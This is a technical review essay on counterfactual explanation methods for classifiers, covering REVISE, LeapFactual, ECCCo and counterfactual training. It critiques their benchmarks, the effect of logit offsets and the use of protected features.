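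Schut and colleagues measured a counterfactual's realism by comparing how well two autoencoders reconstruct it, one trained only on the target class and one only on the original class. Their score, IM1, divides the target autoencoder's reconstruction error by the other's, so a value below 1 means the counterfactual fits the target class better. On MNIST, their method averaged 0.98, compared with 1.11 for the original attack and 1.12 for an earlier method that uses an autoencoder to guide the search. On a table of Boston house prices, the scores were 0.85, 1.50 and 2.55, in the same order.

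The method clearly did best, but its score of 0.98 is barely below 1. The generated digits also had rougher strokes than real ones because the search changes single pixels. Increasing the ensemble size improved the score up to about ten networks. Adversarial training improved the score too, but it also led to larger changes to the image.

An ensemble's certainty about an input is doubtful evidence that the input is realistic, because a whole ensemble can be certain about inputs far from the data. In the one-dimensional example, every accurate classifier gives "high" a probability above 99.99% at x = 5, where real inputs are very rare. The method helps only to the extent that the networks' predictions differ on unfamiliar inputs, and a single network offers no such differences. This is probably part of why the method produced an adversarial-looking 7 from the single MNIST network described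 at the start.

*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. While the target class's probability is below 50%, the search raises it and lowers epistemic uncertainty. After that, the search also lowers aleatoric uncertainty. This order makes sense because a path from one class to another usually has to pass through ambiguous inputs. The method also sums uncertainty over a small ball of points around the counterfactual, so a single point with low uncertainty isn't enough.

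### A separate generator

REVISE, which Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2019, searches the codes of a variational autoencoder instead of the pixels. At each step the decoder G turns a code z into an image, the classifier scores the image, and the gradient flows back through both networks to z. The objective is

loss(f(G(z)), y⁺) + λ · d(x, G(z))

Every candidate is an image the decoder can produce, which rules out most static. But the results also share the decoder's defects, and Schut and colleagues note that a variational autoencoder is likely to produce blurry explanations. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* surveys other generators that can be used instead, including diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step.

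In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. Their network learns a velocity for every point and time, so that following the velocities carries random noise to the codes of real images. To train it, they pick a noise code z₀ and a real code z₁, take a point near the straight line between them, and teach the network to output z₁ − z₀ there. The network also receives the classifier's label for the real image.

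To turn a 9 into a 7, LeapFactual follows the flow backwards from the 9's code with the label "9". This removes the digit's identity but keeps the handwriting style. It then follows the flow forwards with the label "7". Doing this in full would replace the digit completely, and different digits in the same style would all become the same 7. LeapFactual therefore takes many partial steps, which blend the old digit with the new, until the classifier's label changes.

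The search requires only the classifier's labels, not its gradients, so a human annotator could act as the classifier. Cao and colleagues simulated an annotator by using CLIP, a network that matches images to text, to label generated faces as smiling or not. After 20 blending steps, 99.3% of 1,024 faces had the intended label.

On handwritten digits, the classifier put 98.7% of LeapFactual's results in the target class, compared with 82.8% for a search through the codes of the same autoencoder, a method much like REVISE. LeapFactual also changed the handwriting less, with an average relative change in stroke thickness of 0.08, compared with 0.17 for the code search.

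An optional last stage makes the forward steps slightly longer than the backward ones, which pushes the image further into the target class after the label has changed. This matters because the classifier's boundary may be in the wrong place, and an image just beyond it may lack features that real members of the class have. Cao and colleagues call the pushed images reliable counterfactuals.

In a test on photographs of galaxies, a classifier trained on a fifth of the data had an accuracy of 81.1%. Adding a full set of ordinary counterfactuals to its training data, labelled with their target classes, lowered accuracy to 79.7%. Adding reliable ones instead raised it to 82.4%, while training on all the real photographs gave 85.3%. This is fairly good evidence that the reliable counterfactuals fit their labels better. But the further an image moves past the classifier's boundary, the more it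 shows about galaxies and the less it shows about the classifier's mistake. To find the mistake, one would compare the image at which the label changes with the reliable counterfactual.

### ECCCo, term by term

Altmeyer and colleagues want the realism to come from the classifier itself. Their method, Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals (ECCCo), starts at the factual and uses gradient descent to minimise

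loss(f(x′), y⁺) + λ₁ · d(x, x′) + λ₂ · E(x′|y⁺) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

The prediction loss and the distance come from the basic search. The energy E(x′|y⁺) is −f(x′)[y⁺], so lowering it raises the target's logit. The paper's appendix drops the minus sign, so code that followed it would lower the logit. Ω penalizes predictions that leave several labels possible.

The energy term comes from JEM training, which lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of samples. During a counterfactual search, the weights are fixed and the samples don't depend on x′, so the samples' energy is constant and doesn't affect the gradient. This leaves only the energy of x′ in the term.

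If the prediction loss is cross-entropy, it combines with the energy term to maximise

(1 + λ₂) · log p(y⁺|x′) + λ₂ · LSE(f(x′))

Altmeyer and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.1 on every dataset, so the density of the input has about a tenth of the weight of the class probability. But once the prediction is nearly certain, the class probability hardly changes, and the result depends mostly on the balance between energy and distance. The energy may have no lower limit, and they report that the search sometimes overshoots. They penalized the squared energy on one dataset to prevent this.

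The last term uses conformal prediction, which turns class probabilities into a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, say 95%. It works as follows:

1. Hold back some labelled examples from training.
2. Give each of them a score s, which is one minus the classifier's probability for the correct label.
3. Find the value q̂ that 95% of these scores don't exceed.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and keep those that are at most q̂.

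If q̂ is 0.9, a label stays in the set when its probability is at least 10%. The image with 84% for "9", 11% for "4" and 4% for "7" gets the set {9, 4}, so the classifier's output doesn't rule out a 4.

Gradient descent needs a smooth version of step 4. One option is to count each label as σ((q̂ − s)/T), a number between 0 and 1, where T sets how sharp the cutoff is. With T = 0.1, the three labels count as about 1.00, 0.54 and 0.36, for a total of 1.89. Ω is the amount by which this total exceeds one, here 0.89. Lowering Ω pushes the search towards inputs with only one credible label.

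The 95% guarantee applies only to new inputs from the same source as the held-back examples, so it doesn't cover a half-altered 9. In draft replies to reviewers of an earlier version, Altmeyer (posting as Pat Alt) gave this as one possible explanation for the conformal term's limited effect.

ECCCo never draws a sample, although a faithful counterfactual is defined as a draw from p_θ(x|y⁺). It gives the same counterfactual every time for the same factual and settings, and a low-energy point need not be a typical sample. An earlier variant did generate SGLD samples and pulled the counterfactual towards those with the lowest energy. Altmeyer and colleagues discarded it because it was much slower and had difficulty producing plausible counterfactuals.

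A method that keeps its result close to the factual can't satisfy the definition exactly, because a draw from the class density doesn't depend on the factual. ECCCo is more accurately described as searching for a counterfactual that has low energy for the target class.

### The benchmark

Altmeyer and colleagues tested ECCCo on three synthetic, three tabular and two image datasets. In each run they drew 100 factuals and target classes at random. They did 50 runs for each synthetic or tabular dataset and 10 for each image dataset. They also tested a variant, ECCCo+, which searches the first few principal components of the data (the directions in which the data vary most) instead of the original features.

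The table compares an ensemble of five ordinary networks with an ensemble of five JEMs on California Housing, a dataset on house values from the 1990 census. Unfaithfulness (average distance to SGLD samples) and implausibility (average distance to real examples) are calculated only for counterfactuals that reached the target class, while the distance from the factual is calculated for all counterfactuals.

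| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility | Reached the target | Distance from factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 | 100% | 1.05 |
| Plain ensemble | Schut | 4.00 | 1.15 | 100% | 1.55 |
| Plain ensemble | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 74% | 5.42 |
| Plain ensemble | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 100% | 4.77 |
| Plain ensemble | ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 97% | 4.22 |
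| JEM ensemble | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 | 100% | 1.23 |
| JEM ensemble | Schut | 1.59 | 1.10 | 100% | 3.08 |
| JEM ensemble | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 | 62% | 5.29 |
| JEM ensemble | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 | 100% | 2.28 |
| JEM ensemble | ECCCo+ | 1.28 | 0.60 | 100% | 3.41 |

With the plain ensemble, ECCCo's unfaithfulness is 9% lower than that of the basic search, but its implausibility is 72% higher. With the JEM ensemble, its unfaithfulness is 18% lower and its implausibility is 30% lower. Altmeyer and colleagues hoped for this pattern, since a counterfactual that follows the classifier's density should look realistic only when that density is realistic.

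The energy term accounts for almost all of the difference between ECCCo and the basic search. On the plain ensemble, ECCCo scored 4.03 and 1.12 without the energy term, practically the same as the basic search, and 3.70 and 1.94 without the conformal term, practically the same as the full method. These numbers don't support Altmeyer and colleagues' claim that minimising uncertainty plays an important role in faithfulness.

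REVISE matched ECCCo's faithfulness on the JEM ensemble without using the energy, although 38% of its searches failed. On a credit dataset, again with a JEM ensemble, REVISE had lower unfaithfulness than ECCCo (1.05 against 1.29, including failed searches), and 40% of its searches failed. When a classifier's density is close to that of the data, a search using a generator trained on the data can apparently find points that are likely under both.

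On MNIST, where distance is measured as structural dissimilarity, we can learn very little from the unfaithfulness scores. For a small plain network, ECCCo scored 0.243, the basic search 0.247 and REVISE 0.248. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, all the methods scored between 0.248 and 0.250. Some of these differences are larger than the variation between runs, but they are tiny, probably because the SGLD samples from these classifiers looked like noise, and all digits are about equally unlike noise.

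The implausibility scores differ more. On the small network, ECCCo had the worst score at 0.420, compared with 0.344 for the basic search and 0.301 for REVISE. But these scores don't closely match how good the images look to people. Altmeyer and colleagues found that ECCCo+ images looked much better than those from REVISE, although REVISE had slightly better scores. They also got better images from REVISE with larger optimisation steps than in the benchmark, so the benchmark may understate how well REVISE can perform.

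### Do better JEMs give better counterfactuals?

Pezzali (2024) tested the connection more directly in *Do Joint Energy-Based Models Produce More Plausible Counterfactual Explanations?*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft that Altmeyer co-supervised. Pezzali used ECCCo without the conformal term on eight combinations of dataset and network.

For each combination, one experiment trained ten JEMs that differed only in their random starting weights. If better generators give more plausible counterfactuals, the JEMs with the lowest generative loss should also produce the counterfactuals with the lowest implausibility. The correlations between the two ranged from −0.63 to 0.51, and most were close to zero. With only ten networks, chance produces a correlation beyond ±0.63 about one time in twenty, so none of these is strong evidence of a link in either direction.

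The other experiment compared a JEM with an ordinary network of the same architecture. The JEM's counterfactuals were somewhat more plausible on simple separable data and for one credit network. They were much less plausible on concentric circles, where implausibility rose from 0.33 with the ordinary network to 1.91 with the JEM. The remaining results were mostly too noisy to show which network did better.

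This is weak evidence because Pezzali had no time to tune the penalties or stabilise the JEM training. One of the MNIST JEMs was only 22% accurate, and just 131 of 4,140 searches on it reached their target.

The generative loss is also a poor measure of quality, because it becomes very low when a network collapses. The collapsed networks in Knopov's runs would have scored about −37 and looked like excellent generators. The thesis does show that training a network as a JEM and running ECCCo with default settings doesn't reliably produce plausible counterfactuals.

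### "If and only if"

Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that ECCCo gives plausible counterfactuals if and only if the classifier has learned plausible explanations for the data, but this claim is too strong in both directions.

The search can fail even with a good classifier. In ECCCo's own benchmark, a JEM classified every test point in the concentric circles dataset correctly, yet ECCCo reached the target class in only 53% of its searches. The basic search did no better, while the method of Schut and colleagues always succeeded.

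Plausible counterfactuals don't strictly require a good classifier. On the small MNIST network, searching over principal components instead of pixels reduced implausibility from 0.420 to 0.306 with the classifier unchanged. Those components come from the training data, so they act as a simple generator and add realism that the classifier lacks.

Logit offsets cause a deeper problem. Only the energy term in ECCCo's objective uses a raw logit. The prediction loss and the conformal term depend on class probabilities, which an offset doesn't change. We can therefore run the search on the three pairs of logits from the one-dimensional example, which give identical predictions everywhere. Starting at −1 with "high" as the target, λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1 and no conformal term, the searches end here:

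| Logits | Without the energy term | With the energy term |
|---|---|---|
| plain | 1.47 | no end point; x′ keeps increasing |
| true | 1.47 | 1.32 |
| shifted | 1.47 | 5.00 |

The "true" pair gives a sensible result, slightly closer to the most typical "high" input at 1. The "shifted" pair gives 5, far outside the usual range of the data. The energy term lowers unfaithfulness from 4.5 to 1.2, measured against correct samples from the shifted density, but raises implausibility from 0.9 to 4.0, measured against the data.

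The same pattern appeared with the plain ensemble on California Housing, but here the classifier's predictions are exactly right. An implausible ECCCo counterfactual alone therefore does not show that anything is wrong with a classifier's decisions.

One benchmark result may be an example of this. For a plain network with 99% accuracy on two clearly separated clusters, ECCCo's counterfactuals were more faithful than the basic search's (unfaithfulness of 0.17, compared with 0.46) but less plausible (implausibility of 0.31, compared with 0.07). The network's logits probably keep growing with distance from the boundary, as in the "plain" pair, so the energy term moves the counterfactuals outwards.

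### Is the offset part of what the network has learned?

One can reply that the offset is a real property of the network. The weights determine the logits, and two networks with different logits are different functions even if they always agree on the class. If the aim is to describe the whole network, we should expect their descriptions to differ. This reply is quite strong for a JEM, because training adjusts the offset to fit the data, so a bad offset means that part of the training has failed.

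But if we accept this reply, a counterfactual that is faithful in this sense explains the logits and not the decisions. Suppose two banks use networks that give every applicant the same probability of repaying a loan but have different offsets. The banks would approve and refuse the same people, yet if both used ECCCo to advise a refused applicant, one could recommend raising their income by £5,000 and the other by £50,000. A bank could even add an offset on purpose to get the advice it preferred, and no test of its decisions would reveal this.

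The reply is also weaker for ordinary classifiers, because their offset may come largely from the starting weights, weight decay and architecture rather than from what the model has learned about the data.

In draft replies to the reviewers, Altmeyer argues that implausible results are valuable because they show that the learned density is high in the wrong places, and that the next step should usually be to improve the model. That is good advice for someone who needs the density, for example to generate samples, but someone who only uses the predictions could do a lot of work to correct the offset without changing any decision.

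### What a generator can hide

A separate generator is still not the safer choice. In the California Housing results, REVISE, which uses a separate generator, has an implausibility of 0.58 with the plain ensemble and 0.59 with the JEM ensemble. Its counterfactuals are about equally realistic for both ensembles, so their realism is not evidence about the classifier. ECCCo's implausibility falls from 1.94 with the plain ensemble to 0.69 with the JEM ensemble.

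In the doctoral thesis *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, Altmeyer (2026) also notes that REVISE depends on its generator. In one of the accompanying propositions, Altmeyer calls "inducing plausibility at all costs" a misguided paradigm for explainable AI.

The hidden faults can be serious. The MNIST network classified the near-copy of a 9 as a 7, which is a fault in its decisions that no logit offset can explain. REVISE is unlikely to find such an image because its decoder tends to produce clean digits.

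In draft replies, Pat Alt suggests using REVISE when usable advice is the priority, and treating a large difference between its counterfactuals and ECCCo's as a sign that the classifier needs work. If someone can still choose the classifier, training it differently may remove the need for a generator, as DAT's altered photographs suggest.

When REVISE and ECCCo disagree, running ECCCo again with log p(y⁺|x′) in place of the target's logit can help test whether the classifier is at fault, because this removes the offset from the search. If the strange counterfactual disappears, the offset probably caused it, and the classifier's decisions may be fine. If it remains, the classifier assigns a high probability to a strange input, and the basic search can find how small a change is enough to cause this.

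## Training on counterfactuals in place of random samples

When a counterfactual looks strange because of the classifier rather than the search, one remedy is to train the classifier differently. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer and colleagues search for counterfactuals while the network is still learning and use them to adjust its weights so that later searches end closer to real examples.

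### One training round

Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 factuals from the training data for a synthetic dataset, or 5,000 for a real one. For each, pick at random a target class that the network doesn't currently predict, and draw a real example of that class.
2. Run ECCCo, the search that penalises energy, from each factual for up to 30 steps. Leave out its conformal term, and stop once the target's probability passes a threshold, usually 50%.
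3. Keep the end point as a finished counterfactual.
4. From the same path, keep the last point at which every feature was still within ε of its original value. This unfinished counterfactual serves as an adversarial example and keeps the factual's label.
5. Spread all of these over the ordinary training batches and update the weights.

The main text and the appendix differ on when a counterfactual is finished, which matters for reproduction. In the main text, it must pass the threshold, but the appendix also includes searches that ran out of steps.

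Written in logits, the loss is

−log p_θ(y|x) + λ_div · (f(x′)[y⁺] − f(x⁺)[y⁺]) − λ_adv · log p_θ(y₀|x₀′) + λ_reg · (f(x′)[y⁺]² + f(x⁺)[y⁺]²)

Here x is an ordinary training example with label y, x′ is a finished counterfactual for the target class y⁺, x⁺ is the real example of that class, and x₀′ is the unfinished counterfactual with the factual's label y₀.

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The λ_div term raises the target's logit on the real example and lowers it on the counterfactual, which lowers the real example's energy and raises the counterfactual's. The λ_adv term adds adversarial training with almost no extra computation, because the search has already produced the altered inputs. The last term, weighted by λ_reg, keeps the logits small. Without it, the λ_div term could fall without limit. Altmeyer and colleagues found that too small a λ_reg often made the counterfactuals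 less plausible.

### How this differs from a JEM

The λ_div term resembles the generative loss that Grathwohl and colleagues use, but the inputs whose density it lowers come from a different procedure:

| | JEM | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random noise or an earlier sample | A real input from another class |
| Quantity the search raises | LSE | The target's logit and probability, minus a small penalty for distance |
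| Added noise | A little | None |
| Stopping point | A fixed number of steps | The target's probability passes the threshold |

Starting near the data and stopping early saves computation, but the search visits only the regions between classes. If the network gives a high density to some strange region elsewhere, the counterfactuals may never reach it, and training then won't correct that density.

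Even where the searches do go, the loss doesn't lead to the data class density. Suppose we hold the counterfactuals fixed and consider only the λ_div and λ_reg terms. With λ_div = 0.5 and λ_reg = 0.25, the values for five of the nine datasets in the experiments, their sum is smallest when

f(x)[y⁺] = (p(x) − q(x)) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p is the density of real examples of the target class and q is the density of finished counterfactuals. The logit is therefore 1 wherever real examples occur and counterfactuals don't, however common those examples are. If no counterfactual reaches either plain or crossed 7s, both get a logit of 1, although plain 7s are nine times as common. The cross-entropy terms will change these values, but they depend only on class probabilities and so can't supply the missing information about frequency.

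Whether training can correct a logit offset also depends on the search. In the one-dimensional example, the offset depends on a number a, with a = 0 for the "true" pair and a = 5 for the "shifted" pair. A search that follows only the class probability, in small steps, and stops at 50% always ends at the boundary, x = 0, because a doesn't affect the predictions. The λ_div term then pushes a up when the target is "high" and down by the same amount when the target is "low", so these changes cancel on average and the term can't correct a.

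ECCCo's energy term makes the search depend on a. With the default training settings, a search for "high" on the shifted pair jumps from −1 to about 8.2 in one step and stops. Lowering the logit there pushes a down, which is the right direction. This may be partly why ECCCo generally gave the best results when Altmeyer and colleagues compared training with ECCCo, the basic search and REVISE. Using REVISE often made the counterfactuals less plausible. Its separate autoencoder tends to produce realistic inputs, so training on them can lower the density of inputs that should have a high density.

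Plausible counterfactuals after training are also weak evidence that the density is right. Nijkamp and colleagues trained energy functions on data with two features, where they could compare the learned density with the true one. When they added too little noise during sampling, the short chains produced samples that matched the data, but the learned densities were far too concentrated. With longer chains and about as much noise as they recommend, the densities were nearly right. *Counterfactual Training* uses no noise. Its training may improve the counterfactuals that the search returns without making the density accurate, as in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, which keeps the short sampler and discards the density.

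### Features a person can't change

A refused loan applicant can't become 20 years older, so useful advice can't involve changing age. Holding age fixed during the search is easy, but it creates a problem in training. Suppose the counterfactual is still 30 years old and the real successful applicant is 50. The λ_div term would then teach the network to associate being 50 with success, and the search couldn't change the counterfactual's age in response.

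Altmeyer and colleagues therefore overwrite the real applicant's age with 30 before comparing the two applicants. If a feature can only increase, they overwrite it only when the real applicant has the lower value. The network then has to distinguish the two applicants by the features that can change.

Protecting a feature provably makes a linear classifier, whose logits are weighted sums of the features, less sensitive to that feature relative to the others. The proof assumes that each class has a normal distribution, that all classes share the same variances, and that features are uncorrelated within a class. At least one unprotected feature must also help to distinguish the classes.

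The proof compares the λ_div term's effect on each weight. The term's derivative with respect to the target's weight on feature d is x′_d − x⁺_d. Overwriting makes this derivative zero for a protected feature, while the weights on other useful features tend to grow. For example, if two features start with equal weights and only the unprotected one doubles, the protected feature's share of the total weight falls from a half to a third.

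This argument covers only the direction in which training first pushes the weights. It leaves out the cross-entropy, which would tend to restore the weights that predict best. In a nonlinear network, overwriting can also create applicants who don't exist, such as a 30-year-old with 25 years of loan repayments, and training then raises the network's density for them.

Altmeyer and colleagues tested the idea on nonlinear networks using integrated gradients, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction. They protected age in four real-world tabular datasets and the top and bottom five rows of pixels in MNIST. The median sensitivity to age fell from 0.74 to 0.48 on Adult, a census dataset, and from 0.20 to zero on a dataset of credit card defaults. On Give Me Some Credit, another loan dataset, it rose from 0.16 to 0.71. The median sensitivity to the protected pixels fell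 from 0.35 to 0.17.

They also measured cost, the distance from the factual to a counterfactual that only just reaches the target, with the protected features held fixed. This distance fell by 66% on Give Me Some Credit, where sensitivity to age had risen, and rose by 18% on the credit card data, where that sensitivity had vanished. Lower sensitivity to age therefore doesn't reliably reduce the changes needed in the other features. On average over the nine datasets, the distance fell by 18%, but on MNIST it rose by 35%, probably because small adversarial changes are enough to reach the target with the ordinary network but not with the new one.

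Protecting age also doesn't remove its influence on the decision if another feature, such as length of employment, carries much of the same information. Altmeyer and colleagues add that a bank could misuse the method by steering advice towards features that disadvantaged applicants find hard to change.

### Nine small experiments

The main experiments used four synthetic datasets with two features each, the four tabular datasets and MNIST. The default network had a single hidden layer of 32 units, and the baseline was the same kind of network trained conventionally. The table shows how much counterfactual training reduced each implausibility score and how many searches reached their target. An asterisk marks a change significant at the 1% level.

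| Dataset | Reduction in average distance | Reduction in MMD | Reached target, baseline | Reached target, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles | 58.9%* | 93.8%* | 51% | 100% |
| Separable clusters | 26.3%* | 51.3%* | 100% | 100% |
| Moons | 19.6%* | 8.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Overlapping clusters | −1.9% | −27.7% | 98% | 86% |
| California Housing | 10.7%* | 63.1%* | 100% | 100% |
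| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7%* | 24.8%* | 100% | 94% |
| Credit card default | 10.1%* | 50.4%* | 100% | 72% |
| Adult | 0.2% | 34.4%* | 99% | 68% |
| MNIST | 6.4%* | −70.3% | 100% | 100% |

Average distance and MMD both improved significantly on five datasets, and the result for concentric circles is the most convincing. The average distance can improve when counterfactuals move into an empty centre, but MMD, which compares whole sets, should detect that. The improvement in both scores, together with the rise in successful searches, suggests that the counterfactuals moved towards the data.

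On Adult, the set of counterfactuals became more like the real set, but the average distance hardly changed. This can happen because real examples are far from one another, so even a perfect set of counterfactuals would have a large average distance. Altmeyer and colleagues don't report how real examples score against each other, so we can't tell how much of the possible improvement a 10% reduction represents.

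The MNIST scores are much less informative. The average distance fell from 279 to 261, or from about 0.36 to 0.33 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. The MMD rose by 70%, well within its standard error of 218 percentage points. Both networks had an MMD of 0.02, and part of that could come from repeated draws, because the evaluation draws factuals with replacement and this score mostly detects near-duplicates. The paper's pictures of digits are better evidence than this score, and they look more recognisable after counterfactual training.

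The improvements are less certain than they look, for three reasons. First, the scores include only counterfactuals that reached the target. On the credit card data, 28% of searches on the new network failed and were excluded, and these may have included the least plausible counterfactuals. Second, the standard errors come from redrawing the test inputs, not from retraining the networks, so they don't show how much the results depend on the random starting weights. Third, Altmeyer and colleagues used the same search, ECCCo, to train and evaluate the networks, although they varied the weight of its energy term in the evaluation, so a different search might still find strange counterfactuals.

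Without protected features, the cost fell significantly on four datasets and rose significantly on four others, including by 41% on MNIST. Altmeyer and colleagues expect this trade-off, because training removes low-cost, implausible counterfactuals. They also argue that longer searches would raise the success rates, since each search had only 50 steps.

### Robustness and the ablation

The networks also became much more robust. Under attacks that could change each feature by up to 0.1, the baseline's accuracy fell to almost zero in some cases, while the counterfactually trained networks lost far less. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed about the same except on Give Me Some Credit, where it dropped noticeably. These attacks were simpler than AutoAttack, and on MNIST a change of 0.1 is only 5% of a pixel's range.

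To separate the effects, Altmeyer and colleagues trained some networks without the λ_adv term and others without the λ_div term. The λ_div term accounted for most of the gain in plausibility, perhaps because it had twice the weight. The adversarial term added to the gain on Adult and MNIST. On Adult, relatively few searches finished during training, which left fewer examples for the λ_div term, whereas the adversarial term can use unfinished searches. On the two loan datasets, the full loss gave the best robustness but no better plausibility than the partial versions. Each term improved robustness on its own.

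Altmeyer and colleagues say that the ablation also serves as a comparison with stronger baselines, since one partial version resembles a JEM and the other resembles adversarial training. Both resemblances are loose. The JEM-like version still trains on counterfactuals rather than samples that started from noise, so the ablation can't show whether counterfactuals work better than random samples. The adversarial version uses by-products of a search for a random target class, which are probably weaker than attacks designed to mislead the network as much as possible.

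### The missing comparison

A fair comparison between counterfactual training and a JEM would give both the same network, computing budget and tuning effort. Altmeyer and colleagues tuned the threshold and λ_reg for counterfactual training separately on each dataset, and they say they weren't trying to beat JEMs at generating data. Pezzali's results don't provide a fair comparison either, because those JEMs had default search settings and sometimes trained badly.

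Nobody seems to have tested the method on large photographs either. In the doctoral thesis, Altmeyer warns that the searches could require too much computation to be practical for inputs with many features. For a convolutional network on MNIST, counterfactual training took 30 to 45 minutes, compared with 15 for conventional training, but the searches ran in parallel on 100 processors. JuliaCon's *Teaching Opaque Machine Learning Models Plausible and Actionable Explanations* (2026) describes the software package as fully functional, with room for improvement in its performance and documentation. Using counterfactual training for only the second half of the epochs still gave the desired improvements, so it may be possible to start from an existing classifier.

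DAT would be the most useful comparison for photographs. It combines similar components and already works on ImageNet, but it starts from unrelated images and doesn't stop when the predicted class changes. Training both methods on the same photographs, then changing only the starting images or the stopping rule, would show whether training on counterfactuals in particular helps.
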